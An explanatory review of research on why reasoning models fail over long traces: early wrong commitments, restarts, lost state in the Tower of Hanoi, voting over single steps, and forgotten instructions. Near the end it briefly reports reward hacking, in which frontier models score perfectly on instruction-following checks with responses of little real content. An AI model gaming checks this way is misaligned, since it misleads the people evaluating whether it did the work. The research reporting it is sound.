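The running sum is an imperfect test of step-by-step work, because a network could in principle learn to add a whole list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which computer scientists believe are harder to do in parallel. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. Reasoning again let models complete substantially longer chains. Taking a majority vote among many short attempts barely improved performance on the running sum,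 even when the attempts used as many tokens in total as reasoning would have.

### One wrong step inside a trace

The single-turn test scored only the final sum, so it can't show whether one error in a trace makes another more likely. An early error can also do harm without causing new ones, if the model reasons correctly from a wrong result. When one error leads to more, the remedy is to limit how much the model's earlier text influences what it writes next. In the other case, the model needs to find the wrong result.

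Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied where traces go wrong. They took contest mathematics traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, split them at blank lines, and had Gemini 3 Pro judge each passage, with human checks. They counted a passage as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the right answer. More than 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning occurred in the first 30% of the trace. The model then usually wrote many more passages that were plausible on their own and consistent with the mistake.

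In 43.5% of traces, the judge found exactly one invalid passage. It assessed each passage in light of the preceding ones, so correct deductions from a false premise could pass as valid. In these traces, one error did lasting damage without causing the model to make more errors. This differs from self-conditioning, which may also occur in the traces with several invalid passages.

The errors appear early partly because Zhu and colleagues measure their position as a fraction of the whole trace. Suppose a model makes a mistake in passage 30 of a solution that should take 60 passages, which is halfway through. If the model then continues to passage 150, the same mistake falls in the first 20% of the trace. Failed traces were much longer than successful ones, so the 85% figure must exaggerate how early the trouble starts. The figure also comes from a single small model that is very prone to looping.

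To test whether the failures were bad luck, Zhu and colleagues sampled several new continuations from the last valid passage. In just over 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so those failures depended on a choice that could have gone differently. In the rest, every continuation failed even without the error in the context, which suggests that the model often couldn't take the next step reliably.

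Their method for preventing such errors looks for points where the model is unusually uncertain about its next token. At each one, it tries three short continuations, one normal, one opening with "Wait," and one with "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one in which the model is least uncertain. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy on eight sets of problems rose from 51.3% to 59.8%. But the method also ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait" after using 80% of its 10,000-token budget. Without that rule, accuracy was 53.0%. Most of the gain therefore depended on answering before the budget ran out, so it is weak evidence that the method repaired early mistakes.

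### Restarting before the mistake

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, ran a more direct test by removing the mistake and letting the model continue. They collected 6,000 traces from four models on 1,500 hard mathematics problems. They used another language model, GLM-4.7, to find the earliest wrong commitment in each trace, meaning a false assumption, unjustified leap or bad simplification, but not a small arithmetic slip, that constrained everything after it. They call the commitment a thinking trap if the model never recovered from it.

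GLM-4.7 identified traps in 89% of 484 wrong answers. The rate was 93% for the smallest model (4 billion parameters) and 80% for the largest (120 billion). Human annotators agreed with 93% of the 100 judgments they checked. Still, a high rate is to be expected, because a wrong answer has to contain an uncorrected error somewhere. GLM-4.7 had also been given the right answer and told to identify exactly one trap, though it could report none.

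In the more informative restart experiments, Chen and colleagues cut failed traces at different points, had the model continue from each point, and recorded how often it reached the correct answer.

| Model | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later attempt to check or repair | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
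| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B was more than twice as likely to succeed without the wrong commitment in its context as when it resumed from one of its own attempts to question that commitment. Similarly, QwQ-32B could repair the looping trace when it took over early but not when it took over late. An earlier cut may also leave more of the token limit for a new attempt, which could account for part of the difference. Even after the cut before the trap, the model still faced the problem that had led to the error, and more than four in five continuations failed.

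In practice, a system has to find the trap without knowing the answer. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the trap's position and the chance that the reasoning model would escape unaided. If that chance is at least 60%, the system leaves the trace alone. Below that, it restarts the reasoning model from just before the trap, and at 10% or less it also raises the temperature or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

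Average accuracy on five sets of contest and science problems rose from 48.9% to 50.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 67.0% to 68.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. It fell from 80.6% to 79.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps because restarting a strong model discards work that was nearly right. The restarts also used 31% more tokens than the ordinary attempts, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Finding exactly where to cut the trace seems to matter little for GPT-OSS-20B. On four of the five sets, cutting every trace at the three-quarter mark gave 73.1% accuracy, and the trained system gave 73.9%.

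Late errors can do more harm than early ones. Chen and colleagues found that models escaped from traps in the first fifth of a trace 16% to 20% of the time, and from traps in the last fifth 10% to 11% of the time. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports a similar pattern for errors planted in short solutions to school mathematics problems. A wrong number in the last of four steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 52%, compared with 15% for one in the second step. After a late error, the model has little text left in which to notice it, and a wrong number in the last step may be the final answer itself.

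Reasoning models do notice some of their mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, they recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. Even this higher rate was only 23% on visual puzzles, and on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often. The formula's assumption that models never correct themselves is therefore too pessimistic, though less so on hard problems.

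### A counter that keeps its error

Serval (2026) studied what happens to a single wrong value in an even simpler task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, received 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, add two numbers, copy a code, and say whether the code had appeared before. Its replies stayed in the context, so it could always read the previous count and add one.

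In 20 runs of 400 steps, the counter was never wrong, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. Errors occurred in the other parts of the task, and mistakes about whether a code had appeared before rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. A single accuracy figure for the whole reply would have hidden this difference between the counter and the other parts.

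Serval then changed one reply, around step 100, so that the count was too high by 10. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false value and added one correctly at every later step, so the count was still too high by exactly 10 after 16 to 20 more steps. One error in the history did not make this model worse at adding one, whereas Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy decline as they planted more errors in a harder task. Whether an error leads to new ones probably depends on how many errors there are and how difficult the next step is.

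The counter was also easy to disturb. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered, while the simple additions showed no clear change. The model could still do the work for each record, but it lost the value it was carrying from one record to the next.

A reminder of the true count before each message repaired the planted error within two steps in all 20 runs. It also prevented counter errors in 20 shorter runs with the irrelevant text. With neutral text of the same length in place of the reminder, 19 of 20 runs had errors. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which Serval could test it, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again.

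These results come from one family of models, run without reasoning, on a task where the correct state is trivial to compute. Serval's program could supply the reminder because it only had to count the messages. To supply a similar reminder of an intermediate result in a proof or long calculation, a system would need a source more reliable than the model's own text.

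## The Tower of Hanoi and the loss of intermediate state

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the n − 1 disks above it to the middle peg. The largest disk then moves across, and the other n − 1 go back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

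M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1

Since M(1) = 1, the totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution without adding a new rule. The state here is the position of every disk, rather than the single number in a running sum.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. They reported that accuracy falls to zero beyond a certain difficulty, and questioned whether the models have any general ability to reason. The paper started a dispute that soon reached the newspapers.

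### The collapse

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They also tested o3-mini at two settings and a 32-billion-parameter distillation of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program carried out the proposed moves one by one. An attempt failed if it included an illegal move, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

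The results on the four puzzles differed across three ranges of difficulty. At low difficulty, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and they used fewer tokens. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. At high difficulty, both kinds of model failed completely.

On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks but collapsed at nine. The drop looks abrupt partly because difficulty is counted in disks. The table shows how a hypothetical model that gets 99.5% of moves right at every size would perform, and how long its answer would be at 10 tokens per move.

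| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Chance of an error-free solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost zero |

This model's accuracy on each move stays the same, yet adding three disks takes it from solving half the puzzles to almost none. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this reading. It kept the puzzle at 10 disks, shuffled the disks' labels so that models could not reproduce a memorised solution, and varied only the number of moves they had to write. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

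A constant error rate does not fully explain the failures, because at a constant rate the number of disks should not affect when the first mistake occurs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 with 12.

The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got harder, then fewer near the point of collapse, although most traces were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning effort scales.

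They then put the standard recursive algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that the models struggled with execution rather than planning. The algorithm is so well known that the models had probably learned it already, which makes the lack of improvement less surprising. Following a recursive procedure by hand also requires remembering which nested steps are unfinished, and a model can lose track of those too.

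To address the point about familiarity, the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. Supplying an algorithm again made no difference. But that algorithm tries every move and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to search for a solution, which makes this a poor test of whether models can follow given steps.

### Output limits

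In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the failures came mainly from the design of the test. One objection was that solutions for more than 12 disks exceed the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks needs around 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above 12 from their results.

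This objection doesn't explain the collapse, since an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they chose to cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would leave an incomplete but correct list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. Cutting answers short could still explain some of the failures and part of the drop in tokens.

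*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether the length of the solution explains the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a set number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, though the exact threshold is uncertain because there were only 10 trials per size. It also used fewer tokens per request at that point, even though no request called for the whole solution. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

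Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. The models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. A model can write this program from memory, without tracking the disks' positions. The result therefore weakens the claim that the models did not understand the puzzle, but does not show whether they can carry out hundreds of moves in text.

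Random sampling does not explain the collapse either. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks, one disk fewer than with sampling. But greedy decoding removes only chance, and a model whose most probable move is sometimes wrong will still accumulate errors. Shojaee and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the length of the move list is not the main cause.

### Impossible river crossings

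Lawsen's most damaging objection is that some versions of another of the four puzzles have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For more than three pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people, which makes the crossing impossible for six or more pairs. The models therefore scored zero on those versions.

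The revised paper drops these cases. In those that remain, most models already failed with three pairs, making their first mistake at about the fourth of the 11 moves needed. This result may apply only to the models tested. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, it had little trouble with two-person boats and reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat.

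That last solution is long but easy. Each actor can stay with their own agent throughout. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the cycle repeats for 197 crossings in total. The model needs to remember only how many pairs are left. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where the solutions are much shorter but few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is evidently a poor measure of difficulty unless we also consider how much the model has to keep track of at each step.

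### Tools and newer models

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) objected that the models had no tools. As *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025) summarises the argument, the models' failure to execute a solution within a restrictive test does not show that they cannot reason. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and compare their test to an exam in which students must work out integrals by hand.

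Both sides have a point, since they are asking different questions. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both collapsed on the deep circuits, but they became much more reliable when they could write and run code. Tools therefore help models avoid the collapse, but they don't remove the limit on unaided traces.

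Letting a model try repeatedly and check its work helps less when the model already reasons at length. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test on paper-and-pencil logic puzzles, repeated attempts with checking raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking from 28.6% to 33.3%. The largest gain was 30 percentage points, for a model that does not reason at length.

Newer models collapse at higher levels of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and several others on nine puzzles, each at increasing levels. GPT-5 Pro solved most of them up to the fifth or sixth level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple originally tested, typically failed between the first and third levels on puzzles with many constraints or planning steps. Models got furthest on recursive puzzles such as the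 Tower of Hanoi. The point of collapse therefore depends on the model and the puzzle, and the 2025 thresholds are not fixed limits.

### How the state goes wrong

The Hanoi dispute established roughly where the first wrong move falls, but said little about what the model had lost by then. *The Deterministic Horizon* examines this with a simpler task, in which the model has to rearrange a row of elements by swapping neighbours. To turn 1 2 3 4 into 3 1 4 2, for example, it could write:

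1 2 3 4 → 1 3 2 4 → 3 1 2 4 → 3 1 4 2

The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which is three here. The main test used 5,000 problems with 8, 12 or 16 elements and depths up to 60. A program applied the model's swaps and checked the final order. Other tasks included modular arithmetic, logic circuits, tracing variables through a program, and problems adapted from tests of software repair, web navigation and database queries.

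GPT-4o solved 78% of the swapping problems at depth 10, 34% at depth 30, and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Across the twelve models in the study, which included o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31. The paper calls the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so they might have solved deeper problems at a higher setting.

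To see how the state drifts, the researchers compared the arrangements a model claimed to have reached with those its swaps would really produce. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of arrangements on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50, by which point nearly all the arrangements the model was reasoning about were fictitious.

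The failed traces fell into five groups:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Elements in the wrong positions ("state transposition") | 35% |
| An operation applied wrongly | 27% |
| Stopping too early | 21% |
| Circular reasoning | 11% |
| Complete invention | 6% |

Only about one failure in nine was circular, so a detector that looks for repetition would miss most failures. The two largest groups leave no visible sign like repetition, because a line with two elements swapped looks like a correct one.

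The paper argues that errors become more likely as the trace grows. For GPT-4o, it fits an error rate of 2% per step plus another 0.1 percentage points for each step already taken. The chance of completing m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−0.02 · m − 0.0005 · m(m + 1))

For m = 22, the formula gives 0.50, which matches GPT-4o's measured horizon. The researchers chose the two rates to fit the same data, so the match is not independent evidence. If the rate had stayed at 2%, the horizon would have been about 35 steps. If 95% reliability is required, the formula gives a horizon of only about two steps.

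The deeper problems also tended to have more elements, so the rising error rate could come from a larger state as well as from a longer trace. The researchers acknowledge this and point to the tasks with logic circuits and simple state machines, where they varied the length separately and found horizons in the same range.

They argue that attention spreads more thinly as the trace gets longer, which makes the current state harder to retrieve. The evidence is weak. Attention did become more spread out, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the tokens that hold the state, which they did not measure separately. A shortage of context is unlikely to be the cause, since cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed its horizon.

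### Handing exact steps to a tool

Instructions and training raised accuracy only slightly. Encouraging the models to reason longer added about one percentage point, and telling them how many swaps the shortest solution needed added 3.6 to 6.9 points. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 traces of the ideal length added 0.9 points, though a larger model or more examples might have produced a larger gain.

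Access to a search program made a much bigger difference. On problems deeper than 20 swaps, it raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%, depending on the model. Models made the remaining errors when passing the problem to the program or copying out its answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* therefore recommends that models choose the tool and interpret the result, but leave long sequences of exact steps to software.

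This comparison favours tools, because the search program solved the whole puzzle and was never wrong. No such program exists for most of the work people give to reasoning models. When a program can solve only part of a task exactly, the model still has to recognise that part and describe it correctly to the tool.

### A million moves without a long trace

A system can also keep the state outside the model and let the model choose the moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

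MAKER calls a language model afresh for each step. The model receives the current position and returns one move and the resulting position, which software passes to the next call. Because the model never has to read a long history of earlier moves, it can't be distracted by that history or led to repeat old mistakes.

Short calls alone would not have been enough, because even rare errors add up over a million steps. MAKER therefore asks for each step several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of accepting the right one is

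1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in 970,000, which leaves a 34% chance of a perfect run over 1,048,575 steps. With k = 4, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in 96 million, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%. Each step then needs about four votes on average, for a total of about 4.3 million calls.

Voting works because the steps are so small. If each call had to produce 100 moves at the same 99% accuracy per move, it would get them all right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the wrong calls all gave the same answer, adding votes would then make the error more certain. In practice the wrong answers would differ, but correct ones would still become rare as the blocks got longer.

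The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If a particular position misleads the model in most attempts, the wrong move wins the vote. To reduce this risk, MAKER discards answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, on the assumption that they may contain other errors too. With these safeguards, relatively small non-reasoning models were sufficient.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the puzzle into stages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at eight disks. Their test used one answer per stage, so a single mistake ended the run. The model also had to work out for itself how to continue from the middle of the puzzle.

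Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already defined the steps, and they describe automating this division as an open problem. The division is obvious for the Tower of Hanoi, since every step is one move and a short list of positions contains everything about the past that matters. In a mathematical proof, nobody knows the steps in advance and a later step may depend on any earlier result, so it is unclear what each call should receive. Votes are also harder to count, because MAKER compares answers by exact match and two correct proof steps can use different words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but its mistakes would then affect the vote.

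## Instructions forgotten during long reasoning

A model reads an instruction such as "use no commas" at the start, and may not have to apply it until it has written thousands of tokens of mathematics. The instruction should still be easier to keep track of than the position of every disk in a puzzle, because it never changes. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how often reasoning models still follow such instructions in their final answers.

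The MathIF benchmark has 420 problems, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME contest questions. Each problem comes with one, two or three instructions that a short program can check. The 15 kinds of instruction concern the response's length, its wording, its format, or how it begins and ends.

Suppose, for example, that a farmer plants 14 rows of 12 trees and 9 of them die. The model has to say how many are left, use no commas in its answer, and finish with the exact phrase "Any other questions?" An invented trace might run:

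> 14 rows of 12 trees make 14 × 12 = 168 trees. Nine die, so 168 − 9 = 159 are left. Wait, let me check the product. 14 × 10 = 140 and 14 × 2 = 28, which makes 168. The answer is 159.

The model then answers:

> The farmer planted 168 trees and 9 of them died. That leaves 159 trees.

The number is right and there are no commas, but the closing phrase is missing. MathIF scores obedience in two ways. If I(Cᵢ) is 1 when the response obeys instruction i and 0 when it doesn't, then for n instructions

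hard accuracy = I(C₁) · I(C₂) · … · I(Cₙ)

soft accuracy = (I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(Cₙ)) / n

Here the hard accuracy is 0 and the soft accuracy is 0.5. MathIF scores the mathematics separately.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at temperature 1 with a 16,384-token limit. The table shows hard accuracy for six of the models and how often they solved the problems with and without the instructions.

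| Model | Obeyed every instruction | Correct without instructions | Correct with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2% | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6% | 44.1% | 44.3% |

Qwen3-14B had the highest score of all 23, and it still broke at least one instruction in about half of its responses.

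Fu and colleagues see a trade-off between intelligence and obedience, partly on the weak evidence that the small models they examined rarely solved a problem and obeyed every instruction in the same response. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 31.7% of the problems and obeyed fully in 17.1% of cases, so it would do both only 5.4% of the time if the two were independent. In the table, the models that are better at mathematics are mostly more obedient too. Comparing a model with itself gives better evidence.

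### Longer traces and repeated instructions

Fu and colleagues sorted responses from three models into six groups by trace length and found that the models followed instructions less often in the longest group than in the shortest. Problem difficulty could explain this, since Qwen3-14B followed all its instructions on 71.1% of GSM8K problems but only 20.0% of AIME problems, which take much longer to solve. Non-termination may also contribute, since a model that never reaches its answer can't write a required closing phrase.

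Their next experiment kept the problems the same. Each time R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B tried to end its reasoning on a GSM8K problem, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of these extensions from two to eight. Problem difficulty can't explain the decline, though models don't normally have to keep reasoning after they have finished.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a long trace weakens the model's attention to the instruction by separating it from the answer. To test this, they added "Wait" at the end of the trace and repeated the instruction just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a smaller gain in hard accuracy (17.1% to 21.7%) and a larger drop in problems solved (31.7% to 22.4%). Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft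 accuracy rose only from 32.3% to 33.1%, and its share of problems solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

Restating the instruction right before the answer removed a little over a quarter of Qwen3-32B's failures, but the shorter distance may not account for all of that improvement, because repetition also adds emphasis. Repeating the instruction at the start of the trace would have separated the two effects. Even with the instruction restated, Qwen3-32B broke at least one rule in about 41% of cases, so distance doesn't explain most of its failures.

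How often models forget an instruction also depends on its kind. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* reports that when models also had to solve a school mathematics problem, they most often forgot instructions about the end of the response. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while compliance with rules against commas or particular words barely fell. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) finds the reverse in long conversations, where models increasingly break prohibitions but keep making required additions. A likely reason is that each reply containing a required addition serves as an example for the next, whereas a single response has only one ending. The second paper acknowledges that this explanation fits its data, but considers weakening attention the main cause.

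### Measuring attention to the instruction

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this attention directly in *When Thinking Fails*. They first compared models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and almost every model did worse with reasoning. On IFEval, a set of 541 requests with simple, checkable instructions, reasoning lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

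For two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, they then calculated

αₜ = (1 / |C|) · Σ aₜ(j)

where C is the set of instruction tokens in the prompt, the sum runs over each token j in C, and aₜ(j) is the average attention the model pays to token j when it writes token t. They averaged αₜ over the answer. It was usually lower when the model had reasoned first, and the drop tended to be larger where reasoning had made obedience worse.

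Some of the drop in attention to the instructions is automatic, because attention weights add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.005. After 800 more tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.001. The difference in this drop between the cases that got worse and the others is more informative, but it is still only a correlation.

*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring attention scores before the model normalizes them to sum to 1. Inserting neutral filler between an important reasoning step and the answer lowered the score for that step by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B-it. The test concerned intermediate insights rather than instructions, but it shows that distance alone can weaken attention and that the effect varies considerably between models.

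Two results complicate the attention account. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and how much it helped or harmed instruction-following, with coefficients from −0.18 to 0.15. This contradicts Fu and colleagues, although most of Li and colleagues' models reasoned only because the prompt told them to, so their traces were probably much shorter. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that in seven models, attention to the instructions was higher in failed attempts at mathematics than in successful ones, especially near the end. Failure here seems to mean a wrong solution. Attention to an instruction may take attention away from the problem, which would fit the loss of correct answers when Fu and colleagues restated the instruction.

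Some failures that look like forgotten instructions may have other causes. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model was told to write a hotel advertisement without commas, after repeating the entire request. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied the request in full, including a sentence that contained a comma, and so broke the comma rule. Li and colleagues say that reasoning distracted the model from a simple rule, but the two instructions conflict if taken literally. In another example, the model wrote an Italian haiku without commas and still failed the comma check. Li and colleagues blame the commas in its reasoning, which would mean the failure was in the trace, not the answer.

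### Instructions about the trace itself

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow instructions in the reasoning trace separately from the main response. They gave six open reasoning models 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each with an instruction that applied to either the trace or the response. The six kinds of instruction included using a certain language, staying under a word limit, and writing only in capitals.

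On average, the models followed the instructions in 57.3% of responses but only 15.6% of traces. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the highest rate for responses, at 78.7%, but followed the instructions in only 25.0% of its traces. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model wrote a trace entirely in capitals or in JSON, a standard data format. The invented trace about the trees would also fail if the comma rule applied to it.

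Distance from the prompt can't explain why models follow instructions less well in the trace than in the response, because the trace is closer to the prompt. The models might have failed to identify which text counted as their reasoning, but when Kwon and colleagues explicitly named the markers around the trace, the results for three models did not change significantly.

Models also obeyed instructions in the trace less on harder sets of questions. After Kwon and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation between obedience and accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking but stayed at 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B. Length therefore seems to matter more in some models than others, though each correlation is based on only five sets.

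Telling a model that its trace had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average. Compliance still remained below 45% in every model, and part of the gain came from second traces that met the word limit because they were shorter. Training GPT-OSS-20B on 238 traces that followed the instruction raised its compliance from 11% to 27% but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%.

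### What training rewards

Kwon and colleagues suspect that models fail to follow instructions about the trace because training rewards correct answers and gives little weight to how they reason. Training could also explain why models forget instructions about the answer, since adding a requested closing phrase doesn't increase a reward that depends on getting the right number.

Fu and colleagues' training experiments partly support this. Before reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B followed all instructions in 16.0% of cases. The rate was 7.9% after training on correct traces from QwQ-32B, and 10.5% after reinforcement learning alone with a reward for correct answers. In two Qwen models already specialised in mathematics, the rate was already low and fell by only one or two percentage points. Such training usually also makes traces longer, so these results don't separate the two explanations.

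Fu and colleagues further trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning under different length limits, always rewarding only correct answers.

| Limit on length during training | Problems with every instruction obeyed (of 420) | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72 | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 80 | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 69 | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 71 | 40.0% |
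| 8,000 tokens | 60 | 39.8% |

The 1,000-token model became slightly more obedient even though its reward also ignored instructions, which suggests that such a reward is not enough by itself to reduce obedience. But the differences are small, and repeating the training could easily change the models' ranking.

Under the training account, models should also follow instructions better if training rewards them for it. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, report that reinforcement learning aimed at instruction following made reasoning models considerably better at it while preserving their reasoning performance. Models can evidently follow instructions despite long traces. The two explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, training largely determines how well a model follows instructions, and a long trace then makes it somewhat worse at following them.

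Rewarding models for following instructions can lead them to put the instruction before the task, as *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show that frontier models can get perfect scores on instruction-following checks with responses that have little real content. A high instruction-following score is therefore convincing only alongside a measure of whether the model did what the user wanted.

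### Whether newer models forget less

The gap has narrowed in at least one strong model on a related task, but there is no good evidence that it has closed for long reasoning traces. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on something the user mentioned earlier. For example, a user might mention that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi, talk about other things, and then say they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello.

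In short conversations, GPT-5.2 gave the needed reminder 89.8% of the time without reasoning and 98.2% with high reasoning effort. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, the rate was still 92.6%. But when the risk had already passed, it correctly withheld the reminder only 43.9% of the time, and the figure was about the same without reasoning. The 40,000 tokens were mostly inserted dialogue, so the test doesn't show what happens after GPT-5.2 writes a reasoning trace of that length.

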